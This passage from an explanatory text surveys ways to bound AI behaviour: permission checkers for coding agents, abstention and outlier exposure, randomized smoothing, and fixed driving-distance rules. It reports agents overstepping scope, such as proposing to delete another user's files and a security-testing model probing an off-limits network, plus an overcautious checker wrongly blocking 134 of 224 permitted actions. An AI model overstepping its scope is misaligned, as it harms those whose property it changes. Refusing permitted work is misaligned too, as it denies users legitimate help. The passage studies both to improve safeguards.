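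Restrictions that are harmless on their own can also damage a model's other abilities when combined. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) found this in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, where they reduced parts of a small model's network to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking, with settings that could differ between users. Suppose the model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 1, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves the answer right, but together they reduce the margin to −0.2, and the model answers wrongly. On questions not used to choose the settings, suppression fell by half or more, and the setting meant to suppress hacking knowledge no longer did so at all.

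### What an agent may change

Software agents need limits on what they do as well as on what they discuss. Some coding agents have a permission checker, usually a second language model, that approves or blocks each action so that the user does not have to. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete another person's files, and the checker approves.

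The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions that their agents proposed, mainly because they lacked information. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request, for instance that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a certain owner and project. On the same recorded actions, wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong blocks fell from 10–42% to 2–3%.

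When the agents repeated the whole tasks with these statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks with the right final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Here the limit made the agents more useful, presumably because they no longer had to guess what the user meant.

However, the statements came from the benchmark's own answer key, so they were guaranteed to be complete. A real user would have to know all the relevant rules and remember to include them. Even complete statements did not remove every error. In one test, Codex's checker approved 16 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always because the possible damage seemed small or reversible.

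A model can also stop following explicit limits during a long task. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied security testers who used language models to look for weaknesses in computer networks. In one session, the tester named two parts of a network that the model could test, but the model found a third and tested that too. In another, the model suggested an off-limits network as a next target, and the tester selected it from the options. The model then treated this choice as permission, even after identifying the network as outside the original scope.

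### Stopping or asking when an input is unfamiliar

A system can also abstain when it is unsure, by stopping, refusing or asking a person. Let p be the probability that acting will cause an accident, C the cost of the accident and c the cost of stopping. Stopping is cheaper when

p · C > c

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, the pavement robot should stop whenever p, the probability of hitting someone, exceeds 0.1%. Estimating p is difficult because networks can make very confident predictions about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Taylor and colleagues retell an old story about a network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones only because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days. A better system would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud and requested some.

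One method trains a network to be unsure. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich gave a classifier its usual labelled pictures along with a large set of unrelated ones, which they called outliers. For an outlier x′ and K possible classes, they added a second term to the loss:

L(f(x), y) + λ · [−(1/K) · Σ log pₖ(x′)]

Here pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so training pushes the network towards equal probabilities. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had to wrongly flag about 35% of familiar pictures to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Training on outliers reduced this to about 10%, even though the test used different kinds of unfamiliar pictures from those in training.

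The outliers are a kind of counterexample for which the right answer is "none of these". They are easy to collect because nobody has to find a failure first, but they have to be varied and realistic. For example, the network did not learn to detect other kinds of outlier when it was trained on ordinary pictures with random noise added.

In recent tests, permission checkers caught far more out-of-scope actions when they had more information. Yang and colleagues tested nine language models using the same checking procedure. Given only the user's request and the agent's commands, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions on average. They missed 9% when the request stated the scope, and 1% when they were also given the results of earlier commands and details such as who owned each file. A command to cancel job 4127, for example, does not show whose job it is, so no checker could tell from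 the command alone whether to allow it.

The same study has an example of too much caution. When Claude Opus 5.5 was used as a replacement checker for Claude Code, it gave no verdict on any of the 197 actions that reached its second stage of review, and the software blocks any action without a verdict. Missed out-of-scope actions fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

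When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false, as with a language model's refusals. A person who has to check every alarm will eventually answer one carelessly. Even a good question can get a wrong answer, as when a Waymo asked a remote worker whether the school bus ahead had active signals and the worker wrongly said no.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

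For one kind of change to an input, engineers can replace an estimate of safety with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method takes any image classifier and builds a new one that answers by majority vote. Suppose the input is a picture of a stop sign:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, here 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
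2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer. Suppose that 9,000 copies come out as "stop sign".
3. Allow for luck in the draw. With 99.9% confidence, the true share p of noisy copies that the classifier would label "stop sign" is at least 89%.
4. Calculate the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.89 this is about 1.23, so R is about 0.61.

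No change to the picture smaller than R can alter the majority answer. If an attacker makes a change of size d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to that movement separates the "stop sign" copies from the rest. The share of "stop sign" copies then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. This share reaches one half only when d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is R. The proof doesn't rely on a list of attacks, so it also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

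But the guarantee covers only one perturbation set, the changes of total size below R. Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. In a CIFAR-10-sized picture, a radius of 0.61 allows an attacker to change all 3,072 numbers by about 3 steps out of 255. Adversarial training on such pictures usually allows changes of 8 steps, which can add up to a distance of 1.74. Within the 0.61 radius, a sticker of nine by nine pixels could change each number it covers by only about 10 steps, which would make it nearly invisible, while a black sticker on a white sign changes them by 255.

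The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes. If the classifier labels the stop sign "speed limit" in 89% of the copies, that mistake gets the same radius as a correct label would. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail the classifier needs, and classifying thousands of copies of each picture is slow for a car that must react within a fraction of a second.

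### Fixed rules around a learned driver

Engineers can let a trained model propose how to drive and have ordinary code check the proposal. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye, provides rules for such code under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best-known rule gives the minimum safe distance behind another car in the same lane:

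d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

The car behind travels at speed v and the car ahead at speed w. The formula covers the case where the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as B. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a, and then brakes at b or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 5 and B is 8. Then

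d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 39.1 ≈ 41 metres

The formula gives the same answer whether the car ahead brakes for a horse, a ball or a reason nobody has thought of, so nobody has to list the reasons. But it relies on measurements and assumptions, and a fairly small error in one of them can matter a lot.

| What is different from the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 m |
| The car ahead is travelling at 23 m/s, but the sensors measure 25 | 47 m |
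| The car behind can brake at only 4 m/s² | 58 m |
| The car behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 79 m |
| The car ahead hits a fallen tree and stops at once | 80 m |

The extra second in the fourth row equals the delay that Uber built into its test car's emergency response. Perception is a more basic problem, because the code cannot keep a safe distance from something the sensors have not detected. A new kind of obstacle can therefore make the rule fail, even though the rule does not mention obstacles.

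The rules also assume that other people behave within certain limits. The model is meant to keep the car from causing a crash, but another driver can still run into it from behind. Engineers could assume worse behaviour, such as every car ahead stopping instantly, but the car would then have to leave an 80-metre gap. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

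Software agents can be limited in a similar way. Siddiqui and colleagues describe systems that label each piece of information by how far it can be trusted and track which pieces influenced an output. Ordinary code could then block any bank transfer influenced by an untrusted web page, whatever the model proposes. The guarantee holds only if the labels are right, and tracking the influences can take more computation than producing the answer.

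### Costs, and how these methods combine with retraining

All of these methods reduce the number of failures that someone has to list, but each requires something else instead. A limit can also be too strict or too loose, and these two mistakes often harm different people.

| Method | What someone must specify | Who pays if the limit is too tight | Who pays if it is too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions that the car can check | People who cannot get a ride | People on the approved roads |
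| Conservative concept | Good examples and a measure of similarity | The user, who gets less done | Anyone harmed by an odd case that still qualifies |
| Scope for a language model | A purpose, and usually sample requests to refuse | Users with proper requests | The company that runs the model, or outsiders |
| Scope for an agent | What it may change, and whose | The user, who has to step in more often | The owner of whatever the agent changes |
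| Abstention | A threshold, and often sample outliers | Whoever answers the questions or waits behind a stopped car | People in situations the system wrongly treats as familiar |
| Randomised smoothing | A noise level and a measure of distance | Users, through lower accuracy and slower answers | Anyone harmed by a change outside the radius |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Response times and limits on braking and acceleration | Passengers, through slower trips | Other road users |

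A limit that is too tight causes complaints every day, while one that is too loose may cause no trouble for months and then cause an accident. Developers therefore have a constant reason to loosen their limits. Uber's delay, for example, was meant to prevent needless braking. Recording near misses as carefully as complaints would help to correct this bias.

Counterexamples remain useful with every method, but they can be used for more than retraining. When a car fails in fog, engineers can retrain its detector, remove fog from the approved conditions or make the car stop at a lower estimated risk of an accident. The last two take effect at once and give the engineers time to retrain the detector properly. Needless stops and refusals are counterexamples too. The control scenes used to teach Luo and colleagues' driving model not to brake at every parked vehicle could also teach an outlier detector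 which scenes not to flag. Developers can also improve the model's behaviour within the limit, for example by training it on the reasons for a rule.

Retraining affects some limits more than others. A following-distance rule in ordinary code stays the same when the driving model changes, and randomised smoothing calculates a new radius for each picture using the current classifier. But a probe that reads a model's activations may stop working after an update, because the same activations may now represent something different. Engineers should retest such a probe with every new version of the model, using outliers kept out of the probe's training.

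Combining several limits helps most when they fail in different cases. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous situations will both miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but they may miss the same 10% if both rely on the same camera and it fails. If a network fails to detect traffic cones, a domain that excludes construction zones, a detector for unfamiliar scenes and a safe-distance rule can all fail at once. A map of planned closures or a second type of sensor would add more protection than another rule that depends on the same images.
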